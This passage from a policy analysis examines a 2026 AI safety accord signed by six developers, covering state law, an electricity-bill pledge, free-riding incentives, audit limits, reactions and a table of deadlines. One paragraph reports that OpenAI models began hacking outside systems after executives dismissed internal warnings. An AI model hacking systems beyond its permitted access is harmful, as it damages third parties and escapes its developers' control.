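The laws could also give parts of the accord legal force. If a company writes its new controls into the safety framework it publishes under California's law, it has to follow them or risk a fine. The accord could add most through its external audit, because California requires developers to disclose how far outsiders took part in evaluating a model but does not require an audit.

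The accord says it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". AI Central predicts that such laws would favour the six signatories, because they would already have the required teams and committees, while smaller developers would have to pay for them. That could happen, but a law could exempt small developers from its main duties, as California's does. Congress could also replace stricter state rules with a national law that required little more than the accord, which would suit companies that want to avoid new obligations.

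### The pledge on electricity bills

In March 2026, before the accord, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed another pledge with Trump, the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, at the White House. They promised to pay for the power supply and grid upgrades that their data centres need, so that households would not have to. Amazon and Microsoft signed that pledge, so a general refusal to sign pledges with Trump does not explain their absence from the accord.

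There appears to be no public record of whether the companies have kept the electricity pledge. Power plants take years to build, and state regulators help decide how utilities divide the cost of the grid among their customers. Household bills also change for other reasons, such as the price of gas. A fair test would compare what each data centre costs the grid with what its owner pays, but much of that information is in private contracts.

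On the day of the accord, Trump said that executives had agreed to do more for communities near data centres, by supporting local schools or taking steps to reduce energy costs. This new promise is looser than the March pledge on the same subject, and it makes it harder for the public to follow what happened to that pledge, though it does not show that the executives had broken it.

### How far does the evidence from other industries carry over?

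The accord has only six signatories, which should help. In the earlier example of free riding, a company that broke a pledge with fifty signatories faced an expected cost of 8 from regulation. With six signatories, the expected cost is 67 (0.5 ÷ 6 × 800). Journalists and officials can also follow six companies more easily than the 1,294 in 33/50.

Rivalry makes the accord less likely to be kept. Trump describes AI as a race with China in which there is no "second place", and each signatory also competes with the other five. Rivalry should have little effect on the first deadlines, because hiring an auditor does not delay a product. It will matter when an auditor finds a fault in a model about to go on sale. The nuclear power industry's inspectors never faced this problem to the same degree.

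AI also changes much faster than the industries in the older studies. The 33/50 programme tracked the same 17 chemicals for seven years. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September, so an audit can be out of date within months. New risks can appear just as quickly. At the meeting on 3 December, officials and companies also addressed fears that recent discoveries by AI companies could weaken data encryption. They said the discoveries did not pose an "immediate and widespread threat".

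Secrecy is a greater obstacle. Outsiders could monitor the soy moratorium with satellite images, but they have no similar way to see what happens while a company trains a model. They depend on the company, its employees or an auditor with access for that information, so p, the chance that they notice a breach, may stay low even if journalists watch closely.

AI pledges also differ from pollution pledges in the harm a small breach can do. A company that narrowly misses a pollution target usually does slightly more damage. With AI, controls might work every day of the year but one, and the harm could come on that day. The company could still truthfully report near-perfect compliance for the year, and outsiders may learn of the breach only because of the damage, as with the factory collapse in Bangladesh.

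On the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). If so, people at OpenAI saw the danger, but executives did not act on their warnings. An internal team, the accord's second layer, would not have solved that problem alone. A board committee might have, but only if the warnings had reached it and it had been willing to overrule the executives.

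Companies in several industries, and AI developers after Seoul, have often kept promises that had deadlines and required little sacrifice, so companies will probably keep similar promises in the 2026 accord. Success rates such as the 76% in 33/50 are little help in predicting whether a company would hold back a valuable model, because few of those firms faced a comparable choice.

### What supporters and critics expect

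Zuckerberg called the accord a "significant positive step" that should give people more confidence in the technology. Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei also signed but was more cautious, calling it "a start". Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought the accord's intention balanced regulation with the freedom to innovate. The National Law Review says detailed technical rules could quickly become obsolete, while independent assessors can adapt their tests as models change.

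Critics expect the accord to do too little. Senator Elizabeth Warren called it "a recipe for disaster". Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university as Narayanan, doubted that it was wise to trust self-policing so much and warned that hacking incidents would have greater consequences as models improved. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the current race could reduce the risks.

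Supporters and critics of the accord hardly disagree about whether the companies will do what they signed. A supporter could be right that all six will have auditors by January even if a critic is right that the auditors will not prevent the next incident. The two sides disagree mainly about whether an auditor's warning would change a company's decision when heeding it would lose the company money, and nobody can tell that from the text of the accord.

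Even if each company is very likely to meet the December deadline, at least one may well miss it. If each has a 90% chance of completing all three steps on time, and the chances are independent, the probability that all six succeed is 0.9⁶, or about 53%. One late company would therefore be weak evidence that the accord was failing, especially as the companies had only four weeks' notice of the date. Three or four late companies would be much stronger evidence.

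### What the deadlines could show

| Step | What meeting the deadline would show | What outsiders might still not know |
|---|---|---|
| Internal team, 31 December | Someone is responsible for checking the controls | Whether the team is new, and whether managers listen to it |
| External auditor, 31 December | The company has hired an outsider | What the auditor can see and what it finds |
| Roadmap, 31 December | What the company plans to do, and by when | Whether the controls will work |
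| Minimum standards, 31 January | The company has adopted some standards | How strict they are and whether staff follow them |
| Board committee meeting, 31 January | Directors have considered the company's compliance | What evidence they saw and what they asked managers to change |

The roadmap is the only step the companies have agreed to announce, so it will be the easiest to check. A company that announces no roadmap by 31 December will have missed the deadline. Silence about the other steps would be harder to interpret, because a company could hire an auditor and tell only the task force.

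The content of the roadmaps will be more informative than their number, because a roadmap could meet the deadline and still omit important details. A useful one would name the auditor and the recipients of its findings, describe the auditor's access to models and staff, and give dates for each control. It would also separate new measures from existing ones, giving outsiders a baseline that the 2023 pledges lacked.

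Meeting either deadline wouldn't show how a company responds to bad news. Better evidence would come later, if an auditor found a serious fault in a model and the company delayed the model's release until it had fixed the fault. Under the current accord, the public might not hear about that either.
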